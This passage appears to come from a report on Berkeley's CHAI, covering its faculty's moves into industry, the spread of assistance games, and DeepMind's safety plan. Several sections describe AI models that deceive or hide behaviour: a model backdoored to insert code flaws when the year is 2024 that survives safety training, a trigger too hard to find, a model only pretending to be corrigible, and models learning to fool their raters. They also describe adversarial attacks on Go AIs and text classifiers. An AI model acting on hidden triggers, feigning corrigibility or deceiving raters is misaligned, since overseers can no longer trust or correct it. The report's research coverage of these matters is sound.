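Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel between them advised at least six of the center's former doctoral students. In 2026 Dragan was directing AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Abbeel was leading the team that builds Amazon's base AI models. Both were still professors at Berkeley that year, at least in title.

### Anca Dragan

Dragan joined Berkeley's faculty around 2015 and ran the InterACT Lab, which develops ways for robots to work with and around people. She was a co-principal investigator of the center and helped found BAIR, according to *Anca Dragan*, an L4DC conference biography from her years as an assistant professor. She had also been a research scientist at Waymo, which shares a parent company with DeepMind.

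Dragan announced her new job on 9 December 2023 in *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk published by FAR.AI (Dragan, 2023). She said she was taking leave from Berkeley because AI was becoming more capable and it was time for her "to contribute alignment work in industry as well". Her former students Hadfield-Menell and Fisac were in the audience, and she noted that they now ran their own groups. Her role at DeepMind covered Google's existing generative AI and the next few generations, and risks ranging from immediate to long-term. She would work in the San Francisco Bay Area, where DeepMind was expanding its safety staff, so she could stay close to Berkeley.

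She spent most of the talk on a problem from her academic research. A machine that infers people's preferences from their behavior needs a model of how people choose. The usual model treats them as noisily rational, meaning they tend to pick the better option and do so more reliably when the difference is large. Under this model, a person picks option A over option B with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is how much better A is than B. That probability is 73% when d is 1 and 95% when d is 3.

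Dragan called this model useful but "completely wrong". Under it, someone who always clicks on the first item in a list would appear to love whatever is at the top. Her group had found that even a tiny error in the model, if it falls in the wrong place, can make the machine disastrously wrong about what the person wants.

They had also found that a better model of the person does lead to a better estimate of their goals under a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, this means that a person's behavior points to one best guess about their goals, and other guesses fit worse the further they are from it. Dragan thought real people probably come close to meeting this condition but don't quite. She said she had made little progress on modeling people and hoped large AI models could help because of what they have learned about human behavior. DeepMind was a good place to try that, though she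 did not give this as a reason for going.

In February 2024 she told TechCrunch that her new organization at DeepMind aimed to help models understand people's preferences and values, "know what they don't know", resist attacks, and allow for values that differ between people and change over time. The first two aims are very close to the assistance game, though learning preferences was not among the AGI safety team's goals a year later.

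Dragan's responsibilities seem wider than that team's. In *What to optimize for*, the abstract of a talk she gave in July 2025, she wrote that what an AI system should optimize had always interested her more than how to optimize it. She added that this experience was "coming in handy" in making Gemini a useful and safe collaborator. So she probably has some influence over how Gemini behaves for ordinary users, as well as over the precautions against extreme risks.

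### Pieter Abbeel

Abbeel has been a professor at Berkeley since 2008, but he has also worked outside the university for much of the center's history. According to CHAI, he was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016–2017, around the time the center opened. He also co-founded the robotics company Covariant, which Amazon credits with the first commercial foundation model for robotics, a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

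Abbeel joined Amazon through a 2024 deal in which Amazon licensed Covariant's technology and hired its team, GeekWire reported. The Robot Report dates the deal to August and compares it to Amazon's earlier deal with Adept, a start-up that built AI agents. Amazon also licensed Adept's technology and hired most of its staff.

Abbeel's job at Amazon has grown since then. In December 2024 the company opened a San Francisco laboratory for AI agents, led by Adept's co-founder David Luan. Amazon gave Abbeel's title at the time as "Amazon Scholar, Robotics", and he was to work closely with Luan. A year later he was a distinguished scientist, according to Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025). Jassy then put him in charge of frontier model research, the team that builds the base model, which is the general model a company later refines for its products.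 Abbeel was also to continue his existing work at Amazon.

Around mid-2026, Amazon closed the San Francisco site, whose team once had about 80 people. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* called this a retreat from a race that Amazon had never led. A company spokesperson confirmed the closure to GeekWire but said frontier model research would continue under Abbeel. Both accounts could be right, since Amazon may be spending less on its most ambitious AI research while relying more on Abbeel for what remains.

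Abbeel's move is weak evidence that the center's ideas have reached Amazon. When Amazon announced his promotion, it praised his expertise in generative AI and reinforcement learning and what this could do for customers. The center lists AI safety last among his research interests, after several kinds of machine learning. His job is to make Amazon's models more capable, whereas Dragan went to DeepMind to run safety research.

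### Leave, split time and leaving for good

| Professor | Outside post | Dates | Post at Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anca Dragan | Director of AI safety and alignment, Google DeepMind | Announced December 2023, current in July 2026 | Associate professor, announced a leave |
| Pieter Abbeel | Research scientist, OpenAI | 2016–2017 | Professor |
| Pieter Abbeel | Co-founder, Covariant | Until 2024 | Professor |
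| Pieter Abbeel | Head of frontier model research, Amazon | At Amazon since 2024, in this role since December 2025 | Professor |

Dragan described her move as a leave, but TechCrunch reported two months later that she would split her time between DeepMind and Berkeley. The difference matters to students because a professor fully on leave may have little time for them, while one who splits the week can still run a lab. A professor can also take leave from teaching and continue supervising.

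Anca Dragan's public profiles suggest she has kept some of her academic work. In July 2026, FAR.AI's profile *Anca Dragan* listed both her DeepMind and Berkeley posts. That August, the page *Anca Dragan* from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, still described her as running the InterACT Lab. But universities often leave such pages unchanged for years, and neither profile shows how much time she spends with students.

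Professors who found companies help to create their own outside jobs. Abbeel's start-up, Covariant, eventually led to a job for him at a much larger company, so founding a start-up can lead professors into industry even if they never resign from their university. Fisac has a smaller start-up, Vault Robotics, and has stayed at Princeton.

None of the ten professors on the center's September 2026 roster is known to have left university work entirely for a company. Tom Griffiths and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo left Berkeley for another university, Princeton.

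The roster doesn't reliably show who has a company job. It omits Dragan's post at DeepMind and Abbeel's at Amazon. It lists Satinder Singh Baveja, who works on reinforcement learning, only as a professor and laboratory director at the University of Michigan, but he could easily have a company post that the center hasn't recorded.

### What students lose

Economists have tried to measure what happens to students when AI professors leave. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, searched LinkedIn for tenured and tenure-track AI professors at North American universities who joined companies or founded start-ups between 2004 and 2018. They found 211, of whom 141 left their universities completely and 70 kept their academic posts. The number leaving rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018, and Berkeley was among the three universities that lost the most.

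They then looked at 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI start-ups. For each university, they calculated the share of AI professors who left each year and averaged it over the years before each group of students graduated. They controlled for permanent differences between universities, trends that affected all of them, and changes in each one's computer science ranking.

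When the share of tenured AI professors leaving rose by two percentage points a year over six years (one standard deviation), the number of graduates founding AI start-ups fell by about 5%. The average university in the study had seven AI professors, so losing one tenured professor in six years is a slightly larger change.

Graduates who did found an AI start-up also raised less money. An increase of one standard deviation in departures by tenured professors four to six years before graduation was associated with about 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million. Departures by untenured professors had no clear effect. The negative effect was largest when the university had a top-ten computer science department, as Berkeley does, or when the professor worked on deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI.

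Gofman and Jin think that the main cause is lost knowledge. Fewer students learn advanced AI from the people who understand it best. The authors tested several other explanations:

- A general decline at the university or in its city should also have reduced other software start-ups, but it did not.
- The best students might have chosen other universities. But the affected universities enrolled just as many winners of prestigious doctoral fellowships.
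- Professors might have hired their best students, leaving fewer to found companies. In that case recent departures should have mattered most, but departures one to three years before graduation had little effect on the number of founders.

They infer from the longer gap that most of the affected students arrived after the professor had left. That is right for master's students, whose courses last a year or two, but less clear for doctoral students. The center's doctoral alumni most often took five years, so a professor who left four years before a student graduated would have left around the student's first year. Losing an adviser that early could do more harm than never having had one.

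Gofman and Jin's study, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024, is careful, but its numbers don't apply directly to the center. Start-ups are a poor measure of what an alignment researcher has learned. The data end in 2018, and when Gofman and Jin checked four universities, their search had found only 71% of the AI professors. The professors also didn't leave at random, so another cause could explain part of the effect. The idea that specialized knowledge is hard to replace when few people have it probably does apply, because there were very few professors of AI alignment when the center began.

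Gofman (2021), in *The AI brain drain*, reported that students did worse when a professor kept a university post alongside a company job than when the professor left completely. If it holds up, this result is especially relevant to Dragan and Abbeel. He suggested that such professors have less attention for students and prevent the university from hiring a full-time replacement. The most prominent professors are also the most likely to keep their university posts, so their students have more to lose. The result is best treated as tentative because it comes from follow-up work on an early draft and is not in the main text of the 2022 version.

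Students may also lose an active co-author. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) found that AI researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. After a permanent move, the average researcher wrote 65% fewer papers a year, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study. The drop may be smaller for a professor who still has a lab at Berkeley, because students there need papers for their own careers.

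### Who supervises the center's students

Abbeel's outside work has not prevented his students at the center from finishing their doctorates. He worked at OpenAI while Hadfield-Menell and Thanard Kurutach were doctoral students, and Olivia Watkins finished in 2024, the year he joined Amazon. All three had at least one other adviser, which probably reduced the effect of his other jobs on them. The record may omit students who struggled for lack of attention, though.

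Russell does most of the supervision listed on the September 2026 roster. Many students list no adviser, so Dragan and Abbeel may supervise more people than the roster shows. Even so, the center depends heavily on Russell. If he cut back, its students would have few people at Berkeley to help them with the assistance game.

### What a professor in industry can offer

A professor at a company may be able to help students in ways that one at a university cannot, because the professor knows which research problems matter to the company. That knowledge can help a student choose a better thesis topic even if the professor cannot share details. But a Berkeley student probably cannot use Google's computers or examine Gemini's internals just because Dragan works at Google. An internship or a formal collaboration would be a more likely way to get that access.

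Contacts could also lead to jobs. In her 2023 talk, Dragan invited anyone who wanted to work with her on alignment in the Bay Area to get in touch. If professors regularly took their students with them to industry, several of the center's former trainees should now work for Dragan or Abbeel.

The record only slightly supports that idea. Shah, whom Dragan and Abbeel both advised, works with Dragan, but he joined DeepMind in 2020, more than three years before she did. Alex Turner started there at about the same time as Dragan, and Niklas Lauffer followed in 2026. DeepMind was already hiring from the center before Dragan arrived, so neither case shows that she recruited them. None of the 22 former trainees with known posts works at Amazon. Watkins, the most recent of Abbeel's students among them, is at OpenAI, which Abbeel left about seven years before she joined.

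A professor's company job seems to have made little difference to where the center's own trainees went. The many people who trained in Abbeel's wider Berkeley group but were never part of the center may have followed him more often.

The better argument for Dragan's move is that she can influence a product directly. At Berkeley she could publish a method for learning what people want and hope that companies would use it, whereas at DeepMind she can ask a team to build it into Gemini, which reaches far more people than any university robot. A safety director also has to work with product teams and deadlines, and can quickly find out whether an idea fails in practice. The center always wanted its approach to become normal in mainstream AI, and that would be hard without somebody inside the companies.

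Outsiders cannot easily judge how much of this has happened, because companies rarely publish enough about how they train their models for anyone to trace one researcher's influence. Dragan's statement that her Berkeley experience is useful for Gemini is credible, but it is her own account, and she did not name a feature or method that came from that experience.

### The newer professors

The center has added two assistant professors at Berkeley, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, whose work is quite different from Dragan's or Abbeel's. Pierson uses data science and machine learning to study inequality and healthcare, according to CHAI. She planned to take doctoral students starting in fall 2025. Chang works on AI, public health and social science, and builds models of human behavior that can guide policy. Both also belong to Berkeley's program in Computational Precision Health.

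Neither professor's biography mentions alignment, robots or the assistance game. Chang's research is closer than Pierson's to Dragan's, because Chang and Dragan both need accurate models of how people behave. But Chang's models are meant to help policymakers understand whole populations, while Dragan's help a machine infer what one person wants. A student could connect the two lines of research, and a center that wants AI to benefit people has good reason to study health and inequality. However, none of the center's 20 listed doctoral students named Pierson or Chang as an adviser in September 2026.

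Their arrival therefore does little to replace the supervision that Dragan and Abbeel once had more time to give. Gofman reported that a departure had no measurable effect on start-ups when the university replaced the professor with someone of similar standing, and a larger effect when it hired someone untenured or from a lower-ranked university. He studied professors who had left completely, whereas Dragan and Abbeel still have their posts, so Berkeley may not have a vacancy to fill.

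## What the graduates took with them

Russell wanted assistance games to become the "normal approach" in mainstream AI, and by that standard the people the center trained have not spread the idea far. Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT still works on it directly, but it has a very small role in Google DeepMind's safety plan, and FAR.AI's recent research makes no visible use of it. Two of the center's side projects, on making trained agents fail and on designing the environments they train in, have spread further outside Berkeley.

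### Google DeepMind's plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind means to prevent severe harm from AGI. Four of its 30 authors come from the center: Rohin Shah, Alex Turner and Scott Emmons trained there, and Anca Dragan taught there. Shah is the first author and Dragan the last, so the center's people probably had a larger say than four of 30 authors usually would. Michael Dennis, another former student, commented on a draft.

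The plan has two lines of defense. DeepMind first tries to train a model that pursues the goals its developers intend. In case that fails, it also treats the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring its actions. The basic assistance game has no such precaution because its machine shares the person's reward by definition.

Assistance games come up in the discussion of corrigibility, which means that a system cooperates when people try to correct it. Shah and colleagues mention in one sentence the suggestion that agents uncertain about their goals could provide "some of the benefits of corrigibility", crediting it to Hadfield-Menell's 2016 paper and a 2020 paper by Shah. They then describe a simpler approach, in which developers choose data and rewards that train a model to keep people informed and in control, without any new algorithm.

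The two routes can produce the same behavior. A driverless car might ask its passenger about a toll road because the answer would change its estimate of what the passenger wants, or because its developers rewarded it for asking. The difference would matter in situations the developers didn't anticipate. A car in an assistance game would have a reason to ask whenever it was uncertain about something important, but a car that had only been rewarded for asking might stop. Shah and colleagues hope that a model trained to accept correction will keep accepting it in new situations. That hope depends on a clear difference between a model that is corrigible and one that is pretending to be.

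Several of the behaviors they suggest training would also follow from an assistance game. The model could clarify what a user wants before starting a task, check in before an important step it cannot reverse, and act cautiously after unexpectedly negative feedback.

The plan also keeps a role for uncertainty, but now it is mostly uncertainty about whether a model's output is acceptable. DeepMind wants cheap AI "judges" to check a stronger model's outputs and to pass a case to a more expensive reviewer when they are too uncertain to decide. The model under review need not be uncertain about its own goal.

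Other work by the center's people plays a minor role. Research by Smitha Milli and Dragan offers ideas for getting richer feedback than a choice between two answers, which supplies only about one bit of information. Andrea Bajcsy's research on keeping robots safe in unknown surroundings is relevant to what should take over when a monitor blocks an AI's action, though Shah and colleagues think it is unclear how to apply those methods to language models.

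Provable safety, the center's founding goal, is a distant prospect in the plan. Shah and colleagues would like theoretical guarantees, but they are unsure whether any mathematical theory could cover a system that people use in open-ended ways. Proofs about a model's behavior are currently feasible only for small neural networks. For now, they want teams to look for cases where each safety argument fails.

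### MIT and FAR.AI

The table compares DeepMind's plan with the other two bodies of work.

| Body of work | Direct use of assistance games | Related ideas | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's plan, 2025 | One sentence on uncertain agents | Training models to defer, judges that know when they are unsure | AI debate, monitoring, limits on access |
| Hadfield-Menell's group, 2022–2025 | "Open-universe" assistance games | Inferring goals from conversation | Inspecting, attacking and testing models |
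| FAR.AI, 2023–2026 | None found | Early research on learning what people want | Robustness, deception, persuasion, testing safeguards |

Even in Hadfield-Menell's group, only a minority of the work is on assistance games. More of it is on inspecting and attacking models, including Stephen Casper's work on latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity. In DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues cite this method as a possible answer to a difficult kind of deception. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of an enormous number. Testers cannot work out the factors, so they cannot show the model its trigger. But they might be able to create the internal activity that the trigger would cause and train the model to behave well in that state. They would have to avoid creating a state in which the model believes its developers want the bad behavior.

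Gleave's doctoral research was mainly about how to specify rewards and how trained agents fail under attack. In his work on rewards, he developed EPIC, a measure for comparing reward functions. At FAR.AI, the research on attacks has grown much more than the research on rewards.

DeepMind's plan doesn't use the assistance game to decide what to build. Russell could object that looking for the words "assistance game" is too strict a test. In 2022 he wrote that the center had formally shown that many settings studied by other safety groups fit within its framework. If so, DeepMind could be working on special cases of the game without using the name. Even then, the framework would not necessarily have influenced DeepMind's research.

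### Why language models changed the agenda

The center developed the assistance game when AI researchers often worked on robots and game-playing programs. The designers of these systems usually wrote down an objective and could get it wrong. The developers of a language model also choose what to reward, but they cannot be sure what goal the model learns. Shah and colleagues call one form of this problem goal misgeneralization, in which the model learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unintended behavior in new situations.

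An assistance game specifies what a machine should be trying to do, but it doesn't show that training a large neural network will produce such a machine. Turner was already working on this problem as a fellow at the center. According to CHAI, he wanted to know how rewards, learning algorithms and environments combine to form values inside an AI. One of his examples was Pac-Man, where rewarding changes in the score might give an agent an internal rule to move away when a ghost is near.

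Experiments with language models have since made the problem concrete. Shah and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code whenever its instructions gave the year as 2024. Further training to make the model helpful, honest and harmless did not remove this behavior. If ordinary training can leave such behavior in place, defining the goal better won't be enough.

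Language models also produce work that people struggle to judge. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI drafting a contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but they could quickly assess a flaw that a second AI had found in a few lines of it. This is the reasoning behind debate, the main method DeepMind hopes to use to supervise very capable models. The example also shows a weakness in inferring what people want from what they do, because a client who signs a contract without understanding it gives poor evidence of their wishes.

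Shah and colleagues favor methods that a company could quickly add to its existing training process, partly because they think it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They think slower theoretical research still deserves funding, but shouldn't be a leading developer's main safety plan.

Companies also already had RLHF, a way to learn from people's preferences by rewarding a chatbot for answers that people rate highly. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF lacks some of the main benefits of an assistance game. RLHF typically rewards single replies, which discourages a model from asking a clarifying question or hedging when unsure what the user wants. A model can also learn to fool its raters, as one did with the simulated shoppers at Princeton. The industry adopted the idea of learning an objective from people, but mostly left out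 the continuing uncertainty about that objective that Russell considers essential.

The center's own research has broadened too. One of its current fellows, Ben Plaut, studies how models handle unfamiliar inputs and thinks many safety failures come from handling them badly. Another, Khanh Nguyen, works on AI agents that ask people questions when they are uncertain, which is closer to the original program.

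### From falling robots to Go

Gleave wrote his paper on adversarial policies with Dennis, Russell and three others. They started with simulated robots that had learned two-player physical contests by practicing against copies of themselves, then trained a new opponent against each robot without changing the robot. The new opponents often won without playing well. In one contest, a runner had to get past a blocker. The blocker could win by collapsing on the ground in a strange position, after which the runner fell over too.

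The runner had not seen this behavior in training, and seeing it seemed to be the problem. The runner did much better against the strange blocker when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it. An agent could therefore look very capable against normal opponents and still have a weakness that a determined attacker could find.

Simulated game-playing robots are fairly weak systems, so the flaw might have disappeared in stronger ones. Gleave and others, again including Dennis and Russell, tested this on KataGo, a Go program that beats the best human players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that their attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though even amateurs could beat the attacker. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until too late. A strong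 amateur on the team learned the trick and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

Researchers at FAR.AI and their collaborators then tried to repair the weakness by training KataGo against the attacks, repeating that training as new attacks appeared, and using a different kind of neural network. Some of these defenses stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same trick.

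In 2024 Gleave and seven co-authors extended this work to language models that classify text. Gleave's group found, according to Shah and colleagues, that training against attacks becomes a better defense as the models get larger, although attacks remain easy to find. Shah and colleagues also cite Gleave's original paper for the worry that such training may fix only one easily discovered kind of attack at a time.

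This line of research clearly spread from the center to FAR.AI and influenced DeepMind's thinking, and it does not depend on assistance games. In the center's 2022 report, Russell listed the fragility of trained agents under "other research outputs", separately from his new model for AI. The research probably spread easily because a test for hidden weaknesses is useful to anyone who builds AI, whatever they think the machine's objective should be.

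### From mazes to generated worlds

Dennis worked with Russell, Andrew Critch and others on how to choose the situations, such as mazes, in which an agent trains. Random mazes are often too easy or have no useful structure, while a program rewarded for making an agent fail can build mazes with no way out.

Their method uses three learning programs. One builds mazes, and the other two try to solve them. The builder's reward is the second solver's score minus the first solver's, a gap they call regret. It gets no reward for an impossible or trivial maze, because both solvers score the same. The builder therefore learns to make mazes that are solvable but still too hard for the first solver, and the mazes get more complex as that solver improves. In the experiments, agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random ones.

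Shah and colleagues think this could be useful for safety. Training for the lowest possible regret prepares an agent for whichever world would leave it the most room to improve. This discourages overconfidence about which world it is in, which could help it in situations it did not meet in training. The strictest versions would make an agent perform considerably worse, but later work, some of it co-written by Dennis, may reduce that loss in performance. Shah and colleagues also caution that developers had not tested most methods of this kind on the most advanced AI systems.

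At DeepMind, Dennis co-authored the 2024 paper that introduced Genie, a model that turns a single picture into a simple game world that a player can move through. Genie learned this from videos of platform games. One purpose was to supply a nearly unlimited variety of worlds for training general-purpose agents. Genie continues Dennis's work on training environments, but it does not use his method of picking them by regret.

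The research could serve both safety and capability, but the public evidence that it serves capability is stronger. An agent that copes with unfamiliar environments is less likely to cause an accident in them, and it is also more useful to the company that sells it. Better performance in new environments would not show that the agent has the right goal, because an agent with a bad goal could also become better at pursuing it in more environments.

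### Criticisms and replies

Shah, Turner and Emmons put their names to a plan that favors other methods, mostly because of timing and what language models need. Graduates who have worked on assistance games themselves have criticized the approach more directly. *AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw, Justin Svegliato, Russell, Dragan and others, says that researchers had used assistance games only for "very toy problems" and had largely dismissed them for anything complex.

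The first obstacle is computation. The assistant has to keep track of every goal the person might have and choose actions that make sense given all of them. Shah helped show in 2020 that, if the person's behavior is fixed, this amounts to a standard problem in which a single agent cannot see everything it needs to know. Researchers can therefore use existing methods, but such problems are notoriously hard to solve. Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals.

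The assistant also needs an accurate model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper by Fisac, write that a machine cannot reliably serve people's values without one. Dragan described the same problem in her 2023 talk.

*AssistanceZero* is the strongest reply so far to the first objection. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game where players build with blocks. A person knows which house they want, and the assistant must infer this by watching them build. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. Both players earn a point whenever either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake.

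PPO, a popular learning method, did badly. The assistant did not know the goal, so most of its early moves were wrong, and it learned to do almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the person's next actions and the likely rewards, and a separate search program uses those predictions to plan. The table gives the results with a simulated person and houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

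| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The simulated person finished more of the house with 21% fewer actions. In a separate study, the assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions real players needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. It could also learn from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

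These results show that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals, but they are weaker evidence that the method would work for chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues could train on a collection of finished houses and count exactly how many blocks were wrong, but nobody has a similar collection of everything people want from a chatbot. The researchers propose using assistance games instead of RLHF to train language models, and suggest that in programming the hidden goal could be a set of tests the code must pass. Programming is a sensible place to start because a computer can check the answer. Applying the method to advice about a career or an illness will be much harder.

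AssistanceZero performs well in experiments, but that does not prove that it finds the best strategy. Finding the best pair of strategies is intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers learning methods for these games, including a type in which the players communicate. In that type, one player changes its behavior more steadily than the other, so the second player has something stable to learn from.

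*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) presents a faster method that builds on the version of the game in which the person acts partly as a teacher, which Fisac, Gates and Hadfield-Menell studied at Berkeley. That version needs far less computation than the original, but still too much for a robot to work out its strategy while it is helping someone. The new method saves time by planning only a short way ahead and limiting how many times each player reconsiders its response to the other. For some problems the answer is still exact, provided the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. That might be possible for a car that only has to predict whether its passenger will pay a toll, but not for an assistant that learns someone's preferences over several months.

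## How much credit the center can claim

Ten of the 22 former trainees with known posts probably worked on AI safety in their latest job. Nine are fairly easy to identify: Rohin Shah, Sam Toyer, Alex Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dan Hendrycks, Adam Gleave, Lawrence Chan, Daniel Filan and Vael Gates. The tenth is Scott Emmons, who has a general job title but co-wrote Google DeepMind's safety plan. A looser definition that included safe robots, social media feeds and research only partly about safety would add Jaime Fernández Fisac, Dorsa Sadigh, Erdem Biyik, Smitha Milli and Niklas Lauffer.

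How much credit the center can claim for these careers depends on what the same people would have done if CHAI had never opened. The center may have helped start a field that barely existed at universities. Companies may have hired away people the university needed. Or the center may mainly have admitted people who would have worked on AI safety anyway.

### Seeding, draining and selection

Very few professors supervised research on AI alignment in 2016, so a student who worried about advanced AI could find plenty to read online but had little chance of finding a thesis adviser. According to CHAI, more than 1,300 universities have used Russell's textbook, so a thesis under him was unlikely to look eccentric to a hiring committee. Ten years later, people from the center help lead DeepMind's safety team and run a research group at MIT, and some have started nonprofits that train and fund others.

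The center also has a small second generation. Julian Yocum began a doctorate there in 2024 after studying under Hadfield-Menell at MIT, much as Biyik had come from Sadigh's group. This is the best argument that a field grew out of the center, but nobody seems to have made it at length.

The complaint that companies drain universities of AI researchers has better-known advocates in the economists Gofman and Jin, who linked the departure of AI professors to fewer start-ups among their universities' graduates. They were writing about North American universities in general, not CHAI, but the complaint fits some of the center's history, since two of its professors took company posts and few of its recent trainees have become professors. A researcher at a company can mentor people but usually cannot admit doctoral students, so a university that loses a future professor also loses everyone that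 professor would have taught.

But the center's doctoral students go to companies about as often as other AI students at Berkeley do, so any drain affects the whole university. Departures from Berkeley also don't always hurt AI safety. Shah can do research at DeepMind that he could not do on a campus, and company researchers also teach. MATS, the fellowship program where Filan works, asked its alumni about their mentors. The most valuable mentors had more experience and more time to give, and MATS noted that several were safety researchers at large AI companies.

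Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, makes the argument about selection in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). She checked 17 programs that train people for AI safety work, most of which last less than six months. None had published a comparison group, such as rejected applicants, and those that discussed what would have happened without the program asked participants for their opinion. Thomas-Walters suspects that a program can measure how well it picks people and report the result as the effect of its training. Jamie Bernardi, who ran courses at the training organization BlueDot Impact, had made a similar point in 2024. He wrote that people take a course because the subject already interests them, so the organizers never learn which of the participants' later steps the course caused.

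Thomas-Walters and Bernardi's argument about short programs applies fairly well to CHAI, because a student who wants to work on alignment has an obvious reason to seek out Russell. The center also looks for such students. In its biography of Rachel Freedman, a current doctoral student, it says that her undergraduate work on fitting a kidney-exchange algorithm to people's moral judgments makes her "a great fit for CHAI's long-term goal".

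### What people had done before they came

Filan and Turner are the clearest cases of selection, where the center attracted people who were already interested in AI safety. Filan was studying self-modifying AI in 2016, before he worked with Russell, and Turner had switched to AI safety about four years before he became a fellow at the center.

Several current students also arrived with an interest in safety. At Oxford, Freedman co-founded a society for discussing threats to humanity's survival, which met at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center on the same subject. Jiahai Feng had worked on the internals of language models as an undergraduate and wanted to help make AI safe and robust. Johannes Treutlein and Michelle Li had been interns at CHAI. An internship is harder to interpret than Freedman's society, because it could have persuaded someone to stay in the field. If it did,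 the center deserves credit for the internship rather than the doctorate.

The center can claim more credit for Shah's career. He was already convinced that safety mattered when he moved there partway through his doctorate, but the center gave him advisers in his new subject without making him leave Berkeley or start again. Without it he might have finished his original thesis and looked for a way into safety later, or he might have lost interest. Even a delay of two or three years would have mattered, since he joined DeepMind in 2020 and had a large say in its research by 2025.

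Hadfield-Menell also turned toward safety at Berkeley, according to CHAI, but the timing makes it hard to credit the center. He and his advisers published the first assistance game in 2016, the year the center opened, so they had probably begun the work before it existed. Russell, Dragan and Abbeel clearly influenced him, but he might well have written much the same thesis if they had never founded the center. The center may have influenced him by surrounding him with others working on the same problem.

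Michael Dennis also changed research direction, though not clearly toward safety. He is therefore a good example of the center's influence on a person's research, but not of its influence on the number of safety researchers.

So there is useful evidence for five of the 22. Two had started on safety earlier, and three changed course at Berkeley. Most of the other biographies describe a person's research but not when or why they became interested in it. Toyer's undergraduate projects, for example, had nothing to do with AI safety, which suggests his interest came later, but he could have been reading about it for years.

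The center has less control over its intake than a fellowship program does, because Berkeley admits the students. The center's research fellows need no background in AI safety. Cameron Allen, a current fellow, wrote his doctorate at Brown on how machines can plan with simplified models of the world. At the center he has also been exploring how that research could help with alignment. A selection effect does not easily explain his work on alignment, though he may not stay in the field.

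Selection also has limits. A writer who posts as LawrenceC, apparently the center's own Lawrence Chan, collected a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers and compared the first ratings with later ones. According to Thomas-Walters, the average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The senior researcher had at first rated one of the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and the other "below average". Professors may be no better at predicting who will do well. Berkeley could easily have admitted people who already cared about AI safety, but if its professors were no better, it could not have known which of them would become leaders in the field. That part of the outcome would then have to owe something to luck, to training or to the people they met.

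### What drew people into the field

In 2020, Open Philanthropy tried to measure such influences by surveying people who worked on, or were interested in, problems that could affect the very long-term future. Many worked on AI, but others worked on pandemics or on recruiting people to these causes. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people whose careers its advisers thought especially valuable, and 217 replied. The survey probably took about three hours, and each respondent received $200 or gave it to charity.

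Survey respondents first named whatever had most increased the good they expected to do, then rated how much each of 34 organizations, writers' works and discussion groups had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy gave an influence ten points for helping someone a lot, three for helping and one for helping slightly, and subtracted the same amounts for hindering. The highest-scoring influences received about 40 times as many points as the lowest, but none received more than 10% of the total.

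Eli Rose, who ran the survey, named seven influences that did well on most measures:

- 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice
- the Centre for Effective Altruism
- local and university groups in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good
- FHI
- the works of the philosopher Nick Bostrom
- the works of the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky
- the works of the philosopher Peter Singer

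OpenAI, the forum LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality did well on some measures.

CHAI is not among those ten. Open Philanthropy withheld the weaker scores to avoid embarrassing anyone, so there is no clear figure for the center or confirmation that it was on the list of 34. It was probably not a major influence on the group as a whole. Other influences scored higher if CHAI was listed, and if it was not, many respondents could still have written it in, but Open Philanthropy found no unlisted influence that was important to more than a few people.

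The survey gives some support to the selection argument. On average, respondents first heard about effective altruism or related ideas at 20, usually before anyone starts a doctorate. But Open Philanthropy estimated that people often took another two to four years to become involved enough for its advisers to notice them. That puts the decisive period at around 22 to 24, when many people choose a graduate program. A center could have a large effect on them at that age even if they had first learned about the ideas from a book or a student group.

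The survey was also poorly suited to measuring a doctoral center's influence. CHAI had only a few dozen students and postdocs, while a book or career guide can reach thousands of readers, so the center could have changed several people's careers and still scored low. Some of its effect would also have been credited to individuals. When people named what had helped them most, specific individuals received about 30% of the credit that Open Philanthropy could assign to a person, organization, written work or group. Someone who felt that Russell had changed their career might have named him instead of CHAI.

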